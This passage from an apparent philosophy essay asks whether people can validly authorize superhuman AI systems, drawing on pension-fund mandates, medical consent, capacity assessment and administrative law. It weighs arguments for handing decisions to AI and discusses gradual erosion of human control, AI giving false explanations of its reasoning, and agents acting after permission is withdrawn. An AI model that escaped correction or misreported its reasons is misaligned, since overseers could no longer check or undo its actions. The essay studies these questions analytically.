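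This is a serious objection, but part of it is true by definition. Rost calls a gap in ability "radical" when people can no longer evaluate the system well enough for the usual safeguards to work, which already implies that they cannot properly oversee a radically superior system. But a superhuman system is not necessarily radically superior in this sense. Deep Blue played much better chess than its programmers, but they could still tell whether it had won. People can check the pension system's returns but not what its votes have done to shipping, so Raz's theory might justify letting it choose investments but gives much weaker support for letting it vote.

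Rost also considers whether the standard would automatically reject any superhuman governor, because it is built from theories of democracy that assume governors and citizens have roughly comparable minds. Rost replies that the standard gives mixed results for existing institutions. For example, central banks largely pass on accountability, while software that predicts reoffending partly fails on legitimacy. These results show that the standard can distinguish between institutions run by people, but not that a superhuman system could ever pass.

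Rost accepts that two of the failures call for new political theory. People would need to explain what counts as a good justification when they cannot follow the reasoning, and what it means to contest a decision by something far more capable than they are. Someone might develop such a theory, though Rost leaves open whether it could keep the central commitments of democracy. For now, it is fair to conclude that nobody has shown how a radically superior system could have legitimate authority. That is a good reason not to grant it any, but it does not prove that every possible mandate would be invalid.

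### Marriage, children, surgery and central banks

If people could authorize only what they could foresee, many familiar decisions would be invalid too. A couple who marry at 25 cannot know what they will be like at 60. Parents cannot foresee their child's life or what the child will do to other people. The first patient to have a new kind of operation has no earlier patients to ask, and the founders of a central bank cannot tell what it will do in a crisis fifty years later. Few people think this uncertainty alone makes these decisions invalid, so a critic of superhuman mandates has to find a relevant difference.

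| | People affected who did not agree | Can people undo it? | Can people judge how it is going? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marriage | Mainly any children | Yes, by divorce | Yes, the spouses can |
| Having a child | The child, and those the child affects | No | Yes, the family and others can |
| First operation of its kind | Few besides the patient's family | Often not | Mostly, once the results appear |
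| Founding a central bank | Everyone who uses the currency | Yes, the legislature can change the bank's mandate | Yes, for its main task |
| Pension fund and votes | Dockworkers and many others | Partly, and less each year | Yes for returns, hardly for votes |
| Next AI system | Potentially everyone | Perhaps not | Less and less |

Novelty, lack of consent and irreversibility each appear in the other cases too, so none of them alone sets superhuman mandates apart. The operation is new, no child agrees to be born, a central bank affects millions of people who never voted for it, and having a child is irreversible. A critic could say that superhuman mandates are invalid because they combine all three, but would need to explain why the combination matters. Otherwise the rule would look made up to reach the desired answer.

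The last column suggests a better reason. In the familiar cases, people who did not foresee the consequences can usually recognize them later and respond. The spouses can separate, and the legislature can give the central bank a new mandate. Parents cannot undo a birth, but they do not put the child in charge of anyone. If the child grows up to be dangerous, he lives among people of similar abilities, who can understand what he is doing and stop him.

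The Roman dictatorship is an even closer comparison. In an emergency, the Senate could appoint a dictator with full authority, without knowing what he would do with it. But he could serve at most six months and was supposed to preserve the constitution. According to Rost, Cincinnatus took the office in 458 BC, dealt with a military crisis within sixteen days and resigned immediately. Rost attributes the arrangement's success partly to the dictator's limited advantage over other Romans, who could enforce the expectation that he would step down. Emergency powers have tended to grow and last longer where such conditions were weaker.

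The ability to judge and correct a delegate is a principled difference, because requiring it also rules out some mandates to humans, such as making a general ruler for life with nobody able to question or remove him. The requirement still permits many superhuman systems, including a chess program and a system that sorts one person's mail.

However, this reply changes the objection to the pension mandate, which is now that people may be unable to make up for their ignorance later, as the fund loses its staff and the effects of its votes become harder to trace. The trustees' inability to foresee year ten does not make the mandate invalid, since the founders of a central bank could not see that far ahead either. The original argument held that appreciating a mandate means understanding its downstream effects, but a principal who can reliably recognize and correct bad effects may not need to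 foresee them.

There may also be no single moment at which a mandate becomes invalid. Rost describes how legislators might give a system new duties as it performs well, one lawful vote at a time. The system might exceed its mandate in a crisis, and people might then approve because it had helped. The boundaries between its duties and everyone else's might also be unclear. After enough of these steps, the legislature might no longer be able to correct the system. Each vote could have been valid, although no legislature would have had the authority to approve the final arrangement in one vote.

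### The case for handing over decisions

The trustees cannot avoid unforeseeable consequences by refusing to sign. If they keep their human managers, those managers will also vote on mergers, and nobody knows exactly what shipping will look like after ten years of their votes. The uncertainty is much greater for society as a whole, where nobody can appreciate what another thousand years of human government would bring.

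Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, argues that refusing to delegate would probably be the worse choice in the long run. He is a blogger and wrote the piece as a visiting scholar at the research organization Forethought. He thinks people should eventually let AI systems make most high-stakes decisions because the systems could be more virtuous, more intelligent and much faster than people. He also wants these systems to keep examining their moral views and change them for good reasons, instead of locking in what people believe today.

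His main worry is moral error. Most past societies did things that now seem appalling, and he thinks it would be suspicious if the present one were the first to avoid this. He expects that almost all future beings with feelings will be digital minds, and that humans may neglect them much as they now ignore the suffering of wild animals. He guesses that a world guided by a compromise among reasonable moral views would have less than 10 per cent of the value of the best possible world. He expects a world without that guidance if people keep control, and guesses that it would have less than 10 per cent of the compromise world's value, or less than 1 per cent of the best possible world's.

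These numbers make almost any chance of success look worth taking. Suppose the best world is worth 100 points and a world under human control is worth 1. If handing over succeeds with probability *q* and otherwise causes a loss of *L* points, it has the same expected value as keeping control when

100*q* − *L*(1 − *q*) = 1, so *q* = (1 + *L*) / (100 + *L*)

The required chance of success depends heavily on how bad a failure would be.

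| Loss if handing over fails | Chance of success needed |
| --- | --- |
| 0 points | 1% |
| 100 points | 50.5% |
| 1,000 points | 91% |

Bentham's Bulldog thinks giving control of the world to a system with alien values would be extremely bad, so he would set strict conditions for handing over most critical decisions to AI systems. People would first need strong evidence that the systems were not secretly scheming and had stable preferences. The systems would also have to be good at philosophy, open to changing their values, far more intelligent than people, and already successful at lower-stakes work, such as running a company.

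He also considers the objection that handing over power would take away people's say. He replies that voters already let representatives decide for them, and do not let children vote. He adds that humans could keep control of the solar system while AI systems decided what to do with more distant resources. Excluding digital minds from power, he argues, might also disenfranchise far more beings than there are humans. The comparison with representatives is weak, because voters can understand most of what a politician does and remove her at the next election. Keeping the solar system under human control would protect people better, provided the AI systems kept to the arrangement. The argument about digital minds depends on whether such minds could have feelings, which nobody knows.

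### Whether refusal keeps options open

Medical cases do not fully support the possible objection that people who do nothing need no valid authorization, since the courts examined both Northern's and Starson's refusals. Trustees also have a duty to run the fund, so they have to answer for a decision to leave things as they are.

A better reply is that a principal who refuses can usually change their mind. Aguirre ends his essay by saying that people could decide to go further later, with strong safety guarantees and after a global discussion. Similarly, the trustees can keep their managers this year and sign the mandate next year. If they sign now and lose their staff, they may not be able to go back.

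The value of waiting depends on what people learn in the meantime. Suppose handing over has a 60 per cent chance of success, worth 100 points, and a 40 per cent chance of failure, which costs 100. Its expected value today is 60 − 40 = 20 points. Now suppose that people wait until a test shows which result they would get, and that the delay reduces the value of success by a tenth. They hand over only if the test is favourable and otherwise keep human control, worth 1 point:

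0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 1 = 54.4 points

Waiting would be better unless the delay destroyed about two thirds of the value of success. But the calculation assumes a perfect test. If people learned nothing and then delegated anyway, the delay would reduce the expected value to 0.6 × 90 − 40 = 14 points.

Bentham's Bulldog doubts that human control is always the more reversible option. He notes that people have sometimes locked in harmful institutions for very long periods, and he sees no obvious reason why a possible later transfer of power from humans to AI is less risky than one from AI to humans. If people did hand over control early, he would want a legal process for taking it back. But that process would work only if the AI systems respected it or people could still enforce it. Human institutions can also be very hard to change, but people have a better chance of overcoming them than of overcoming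 a system far more capable than they are.

Waiting can still close options, as it would for a nearly insolvent fund. One principal's refusal may also achieve little. If a laboratory refuses to let AI direct its research, a competitor may soon build the more powerful system anyway. Aguirre describes a race in which no company or country feels able to stop alone, because it expects its rivals to continue. The claim that refusal keeps options open is therefore strongest when everyone can refuse together, as the Statement on Superintelligence proposes.

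Neither Aguirre nor Bentham's Bulldog wants people to hand their most important decisions to today's AI systems, and both would allow it later under some conditions. They differ most over who should decide. Aguirre wants humanity to decide deliberately. Bentham's Bulldog thinks democratic participation may be valuable only for the better decisions it produces, and he compares a human veto over a wiser AI to letting a chess beginner veto Magnus Carlsen's moves.

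A beginner who hires Carlsen to play for him wants to win, so he has good reason to accept a move he does not understand. People who authorize an AI system to pursue the moral truth may disagree with it about which outcomes are good. Bentham's Bulldog expects most people to oppose its most important recommendations and thinks the best future might look bizarre to them. If he is right, anyone asked to approve such a mandate would have to know that it could lead to a world they would reject if they saw it now. The public might still approve it, but could not do so on the assumption that the system would give people what they want.

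## Partial appreciation: admitted ignorance, stakes and narrower mandates

The pension trustees cannot describe year ten, but they can appreciate that nobody knows what the system's votes will do, that some possible results are very bad, and that the fund's members and many other people will have to live with the results. This may be enough to meet the criterion. If it is not, people could demand stronger evidence of appreciation only when the stakes are high, or the trustees could narrow the mandate until they can appreciate it. All three positions keep the criterion without invalidating every mandate.

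### Agreeing to unknown risks

Some medical researchers already ask people to agree to risks that nobody can list. Since 2005, the Personal Genome Project at Harvard has published volunteers' genomes together with their health records and other traits. *Harvard Personal Genome Project* (Ball, Bobe and colleagues, 2014) explains why the researchers promise no privacy. DNA can identify the person it came from, and outside researchers had used genealogy databases to identify dozens of "anonymous" donors in other studies. Ball and colleagues think consent based on a promise of anonymity is invalid if the researchers cannot keep the promise.

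Under open consent, volunteers agree that anyone may see their data, and researchers tell them about the known risks. According to *Toward an open access genomics database of South Africans*, volunteers also learn that there may be unanticipated risks. Before enrolling, they must answer every question on an exam correctly.

Of 2,294 accounts created between June 2012 and December 2013, 1,143 led to enrolment and another 674 got no further than the examination. Ball and colleagues think that many of those who dropped out had realized they did not want to take part. Fewer than 1 per cent of those who enrolled later withdrew. Nobody left when outsiders used the project's data to study re-identification, which Ball and colleagues take as proof that the participants had understood what "public" meant.

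This is encouraging, but it comes from the people who run the project, and the examination is weaker evidence than it looks. *An unbiased index to quantify participant's phenotypic contribution to an open-access cohort* mentions that volunteers can retake it as often as they like. Someone who passes on the sixth attempt has found the right answers but may not believe that they apply to him. Of the nine people who gave reasons for withdrawing, five had become worried about privacy only after they enrolled. They could ask the project to delete their data, but they could not recall copies that strangers had already made.

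### Six volunteers in London

In a drug's first human trial, an unknown risk can kill a volunteer within hours. On 13 March 2006, six healthy young men in London received TGN1412, an antibody that the company TeGenero hoped would treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases. Attarwala (2010) reports in *TGN1412* that the dose was 500 times smaller than one that had seemed safe in monkeys. Within minutes, the men's immune systems began releasing large amounts of cytokines, molecules that cause inflammation. All six went into intensive care with several organs failing, and *Living in LALA land?* notes that some suffered permanent injury.

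Suppose a volunteer in such a trial knows that no human has ever taken the drug, that it might injure or kill him in a way nobody expects, and that he is the one who will suffer if it does. He appreciates a great deal, even if he has never heard of cytokines. His consent seems valid, and if it were not, nobody could validly consent to be the first to take a new drug.

The investigators' conduct shows that people can admit their ignorance without really appreciating it. Their own brochure contained a warning about cytokine release, and a few patients had reacted similarly to other antibodies. Attarwala reports that they still left too little time between volunteers and gave the drug to the sixth man after the first had begun to show symptoms. If they had treated one man and waited a few hours, they would probably have spared the other five.

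Precautions are therefore better evidence of appreciation than a signature or an examination. If trustees declare that nobody knows what the votes will do and then dismiss the fund's investment staff, they do not appreciate what they are saying. They probably do if they keep the staff and start with a few minor votes. An assessor can check for these precautions on the day the trustees sign.

### When ignorance has limits

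The drug volunteer does not know how the drug might harm him, but he knows roughly how bad the harm could be. At worst he dies or lives with a terrible injury. Participants in the genome project also know the main kinds of harm they risk, even if they cannot name every way someone might use their data. Both groups bear most of the risk themselves, although a genome also reveals something about a participant's siblings, who did not consent.

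The trustees are in a similar position with the fund's money. They don't know which investments will fail, but they know the fund cannot lose more than it has, and they can work out what its members would live on if it lost everything. The effects of the votes have no comparable limit. The votes could close a port, give one company control of an industry, or change who has political influence in a country, and the trustees cannot tell whether this list includes the most important possibilities.

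A defender could reply that every mandate has a worst case, and that the managers of an AI laboratory can easily state theirs: the next AI system might kill everyone. They can also sincerely believe it. But they learn very little from it, because the same worst case applies to a careful project and a reckless one. Knowing it does not help them judge how likely the disaster is, what lesser harms to expect, or whether a different design would be safer.

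A principal can meet the criterion by appreciating their own ignorance only if they know the rough range of outcomes and either bear most of the risk themselves or have authority over those who do. For example, a woman who buys a locked box in a fair and honest deal is bound by that deal, but her neighbours are not if the box explodes.

### Two ways of getting capacity wrong

A doctor may honour the choice of a patient who lacks capacity and so let them come to harm, or overrule a patient who has capacity and so deny them control over their own life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Buchanan and Brock think the purpose of assessing capacity is to balance these two dangers. If people cared only about freedom, they would honour every choice a patient could express.

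The right balance depends on what is at stake. Suppose a patient will die without a safe treatment. If she lacks capacity, honouring a refusal would kill her, while honouring her consent would do little harm. Buchanan and Brock therefore require more ability for refusal than for consent. An English court took a similar view in *Re T*: "The more serious the decision, the greater the capacity required" (quoted in Berens and Kim, 2022, *Should Assessments of Decision-Making Capacity Be Risk-Sensitive?*).

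*Difficult Capacity Cases*, an interview study of hospital psychiatrists, describes an example of this. An assessor found that a woman with anorexia and difficulty swallowing lacked capacity to decide what to eat. A speech and language therapist then established that certain foods were less likely to choke her than people had thought, and a psychiatrist found that she had capacity. The staff had given her other support too, so the lower risk may not have been the only reason for the change.

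Critics object that a person's abilities don't change with the risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a cooking student who makes a perfect omelette nine times out of ten. She is equally good at it whether a place at chef school or only her breakfast depends on the result. If capacity is an ability, it seems odd that a patient loses some of it because her illness has become more dangerous.

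Berens and Kim reviewed 41 publications on this dispute. They found three positions:

- In 22 publications, the authors want the required level of ability to rise with the risk.
- In 12, the authors keep the level of ability fixed but want stronger evidence that the patient reaches it when the risk is high.
- In seven, the authors endorse neither idea.

Much of the disagreement depends on what people mean by capacity. Nine of the publications treat capacity purely as something inside the person, and none of these supports requiring more ability for riskier decisions. Seventeen treat it as depending partly on circumstances, and 16 of these support the higher requirement. The omelette objection matters less for a mandate to an AI system, because the question there is whether other people should honour the authorization. A higher requirement doesn't imply that the trustees become less able when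 they sign something more dangerous. The same ability may no longer be enough, just as the student's success rate of nine in ten may be good enough for making breakfast but too low for the examination.

The complaint about paternalism is more serious. If assessors can raise the standard whenever they dislike a choice, the promise never to overrule a capable patient means nothing, because they can always call her incapable. *Autonomy, Competence and Non-interference* defends a risk-based standard but warns that people who judge risk wrongly may deny others the right to run their own lives. A regulator who simply disliked AI could do the same to a cautious board.

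### How sure is sure enough

The version that demands stronger evidence can be written as a simple rule. The rule is an illustration and does not come from Buchanan and Brock. Let

- *p* be the probability that the principal appreciates enough of the mandate,
- *H* be the harm of honouring an authorization that the principal did not appreciate,
- *D* be the harm of refusing one that they did appreciate.

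Whoever honours the authorization is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected harm is (1 − *p*)*H*. Whoever refuses it is wrong with probability *p*, so the expected harm is *pD*. Honouring it is at least as good when

(1 − *p*)*H* ≤ *pD*, which means *p* ≥ *H* / (*H* + *D*)

If wrongly honouring the authorization is nine times as bad as wrongly refusing it, then *H* is 9, *D* is 1, and the principal passes if the assessor is at least 90 per cent sure that the principal appreciates enough. If it is 999 times as bad, the assessor has to be at least 99.9 per cent sure.

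Suppose that even the best assessor, questioning the best-informed trustee, can never be more than 98 per cent sure that the trustee meets the appreciation criterion. That figure is generous, because experienced psychiatrists often disagree about the same patient.

| Harm of wrongly honouring (*H*) | Harm of wrongly refusing (*D*) | Certainty needed | Does the best-informed trustee pass? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
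| 1 | 1 | 50% | Yes |
| 9 | 1 | 90% | Yes |
| 99 | 1 | 99% | No |
| 999 | 1 | 99.9% | No |
| 999 | 111 | 90% | Yes |

The trustee is the same person with the same knowledge in every row. In the third and fourth rows, she and everyone else fail because of the stakes, not because of anything in human minds. She may even appreciate the mandate perfectly but fail because nobody can be sure enough that she does. Such universal failure is a reason not to rely on her signature, but it does not show that she is incapable or that the criterion is void.

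In the last row, refusing has become much more harmful, as it would be for a fund about to become insolvent, and the same trustee passes again.

The rule does not help much if the principal appreciates almost nothing. If *p* is 5 per cent, she passes only if wrongly refusing is at least 19 times as bad as wrongly honouring. The value of *p* also depends on what counts as appreciating "enough". It is close to zero if the trustees have to imagine living with the results of year ten, but it could be high if they only have to appreciate their ignorance and take suitable precautions.

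For the next AI system, nobody knows *H* or *D* well enough to use the rule. A critic who expects the system to kill everyone will choose an enormous *H*, so no human will pass. Someone who agrees with Bentham's Bulldog that human control would waste most of the future's value will choose an enormous *D*, so nearly everyone may pass. These two people would disagree about whether the managers pass even if they agreed completely about what the managers appreciate.

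The rule also covers only whether to treat the mandate as the trustees' own decision. A regulator would still need a separate reason to let them make that decision for the dockworkers.

### Shrinking the mandate

A principal can also change *H* and *p*, by asking for less. The trustees could replace their ten-year mandate with one like this:

- Scope: the system chooses investments and recommends how to vote, but people cast the votes on mergers.
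- Duration: the authority ends after one year unless the trustees renew it.
- Reversibility: the fund keeps enough skilled staff to take the work back within three months, and the system may not buy anything that would take longer to sell.
- Staged renewal: the trustees add new powers only after they have checked the results of the old ones and the staff have run the fund alone for a while.

This mandate is easier to appreciate, since the trustees have to think about one year of investments rather than ten years of votes. A mistake also does less damage. If the changes reduced *H* from 999 to 9, the certainty needed would fall from 99.9 to 90 per cent, and the best-informed trustee would pass.

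Reversibility matters most, because people who can undo a decision have less need to foresee its consequences. Tomašev and colleagues would therefore treat drafting an email differently from sending one. For dangerous work, they would grant a system permission only when it needs it and only for as long as the task lasts. They also propose splitting a task into smaller parts until someone can check each result, and giving any subordinate system only the powers it needs for its part.

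### What legislatures do with expert agencies

Legislatures have long delegated to bodies that know more than they do. Congress cannot judge most of a federal agency's technical decisions, and an agency may drift from its purpose or come to serve the industry it regulates. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) looks at how US administrative law handles these problems and suggests similar rules for AI systems that help govern AI. Several of these rules would suit the pension fund.

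Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and it must be extremely explicit if it wants the agency to decide a question of major importance. By the same standard, an instruction to "manage the fund's investments" would not authorize a vote that decides who controls a country's shipping. The trustees would have to name that power, and they could hardly do so without thinking about it. Caputo adds that people might put some matters off limits or keep close control of them. His examples are the thresholds for critical risks and the military use of autonomous AI.

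An agency also should not be the final judge of its own powers. For forty years, US courts deferred to many agencies' interpretations of the laws governing those agencies, until the Supreme Court ended the practice in 2024. If the pension system's instructions are unclear, someone other than the system should decide what they permit.

Courts can supervise an agency without being able to do its work. They check whether it considered the evidence and gave its true reasons, and they reject justifications it invented afterwards. Checking an AI's reasons is harder, since a system may give a false explanation that nobody can distinguish from the true one. Caputo is more hopeful, because researchers may learn to inspect a model's inner workings and monitor its written reasoning more closely than anyone can inspect an official's thoughts. But Tomašev and colleagues caution that a model's written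 reasoning does not always match what is happening inside it.

Finally, agencies must announce many new rules in advance and let the public comment. If the trustees did this before major votes, the dockworkers could tell them how a merger would affect the port, which the system and the trustees might not know. Commenting would not amount to consenting to the merger, but it would give the dockworkers a chance to stop it.

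Caputo calls his analysis preliminary and accepts that much of administrative law does not fit AI. The fit is worst for the most capable systems. A legislature that loses confidence in an agency can hire other experts who understand the work, but after years of relying on a superhuman system, people may have no such experts to turn to.

### Delegation envelopes

Under limits like these, a system must still decide whether each action is allowed. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) proposes that institutions define a "delegation envelope", a set of actions they authorize in advance. The system acts freely inside the envelope and asks at the boundary. Outside it, the system must refer the decision to someone with authority or do nothing.

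An action is inside the envelope only if it is what the person asked for, rests on acceptable evidence, follows an approved method, and falls within the system's authority. Armesto and Kolb give the example of a system that changes an employee's travel plans after a meeting moves. The system must check the company's current travel policy and use airline data less than 15 minutes old. It may reserve a domestic flight in the same cabin if the extra fare is below a limit, but it needs approval before it changes an international trip.

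Often nobody can be certain that an action meets the conditions. The system may then act only if

Pr(all four conditions hold) ≥ α(*R*)

where *R* is the severity of the action, and α is a threshold that never falls as severity rises. This is the idea of demanding more certainty for higher stakes, applied to each action instead of to the whole mandate. A fund could let its system buy ordinary shares when it is 90 per cent sure that a purchase fits its instructions, and require 99.9 per cent before it sells a controlling stake.

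The principal has to appreciate the limits within which the system may act, but does not have to foresee each action. This is easy for travel bookings. For the pension fund, it depends on whether people can judge how severe an action's effects will be before they see them. A vote on a director's pay looks minor, but if it makes her resign, a merger she opposed may go ahead. The system might notice this when no trustee would, so the trustees would have to trust it to classify its own actions honestly.

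Armesto and Kolb, who both work for the software company Taller Technologies, present the proposal as a framework and have not tested it. They stress that "authorized" means only that an action follows the institution's policy, which may be bad.

### Where narrow mandates fail

Frequent renewal protects people only against harm that appears before the next review. Attarwala describes a second drug, fialuridine, which researchers tested against hepatitis B. In animals, doses a hundred times higher had caused no toxic reactions. In a pilot study, researchers gave the drug to 43 patients for two or four weeks and at first found no sign of liver damage. In the thirteenth week of the next trial, one patient suddenly developed liver failure, and the researchers took every patient off the drug. Seven more patients became severely ill after stopping it. Five died, and the other two survived only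 because they received liver transplants.

The researchers had gone step by step, reviewed the results and stopped as soon as they saw a problem. But the harm took longer to appear than the pilot study had lasted, and ending the treatment did not undo it. If a merger takes four years to damage an industry, trustees who renew their mandate annually will renew it about four times before they see any evidence of the damage.

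Ending a mandate may not end its effects either. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, report on a workshop where 30 experts discussed AI agents. An agent trying to book a table may give one restaurant its user's address, fail to get a booking and move on to another restaurant, but the first still has the address. If the agent has passed work to other agents, they may carry on after the user withdraws permission, because nobody has told them to stop.

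Asking people for approval more often isn't a simple remedy. Jenkins and colleagues compare it to website cookie notices, which people have learned to click away without reading. The pension fund could avoid this by asking its staff to approve only the votes that matter most. If it votes on 10,000 resolutions a year, reviewing each for ten minutes would take about 1,700 hours, roughly a full-time job, and ten minutes is far too short for a merger. If only 30 of the votes concern mergers, the staff could spend three days on each, for a total of 90 working days.

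Even mandates that people can easily appreciate may add up to something that nobody authorized, as the thousand small delegations did. Armesto and Kolb address a version of this problem within one organization. A company may let an employee draft payments and approve payments, but forbid her to do both for the same payment. Armesto and Kolb therefore add a condition that applies to the whole sequence of actions, including its total risk. A board could use the same method to limit how many powers it hands over in total, but it would still take a law to limit what the other 999 organizations do.

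Competition also makes narrow mandates hard to maintain. Suppose a fund with a narrow mandate earns 5 per cent a year, and a rival that lets its system do everything earns 6. After ten years, £100 has grown to about £163 in the first fund and £179 in the second. Members will notice the £16 difference sooner than they notice who controls the shipping industry. Each renewal then becomes a chance to widen the mandate a little, and Jenkins and colleagues warn that people can give up their autonomy to AI agents too gradually to notice. A regulator could resist this pressure by setting the same limits for all funds, but a single careful board probably could not hold out for long.

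### The three mandates again

The positions give different results for the three example mandates.

| | One person's mail | Pension fund and votes | Next AI system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Appreciating one's ignorance | Enough, since the owner bears most of the risk and can lose little beyond some letters | Enough for the investments, but not for the votes, whose range of effects nobody knows | Not enough, since the managers know only the worst case and everyone else shares the risk |
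| Demanding more certainty for higher stakes | Almost any adult passes | Trustees may pass for the investments, but probably fail for merger votes unless refusing would also be very harmful | Probably everyone fails, unless refusing is about as dangerous as going ahead |
| Narrowing the mandate | Hardly necessary, though the system could keep discarded letters for a month | Works well for one year of investments with human votes on mergers, if competitors accept similar limits | Works for single experiments, but less well for the system they produce |

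The mandate for the next AI system is the hardest to narrow. The laboratory's managers could authorize one experiment at a time, limit the computing power for each, and let people decide which results go into the new system. They could also decide separately whether to release it. But all the approved choices end up in one system, and people who can appreciate each experiment may still not appreciate what the combination will do.

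The managers could keep narrowing the mandate until they understood every design choice and how the choices fit together. They would then be authorizing research that their own staff could nearly have done, and giving up most of the reason for using a superhuman system.
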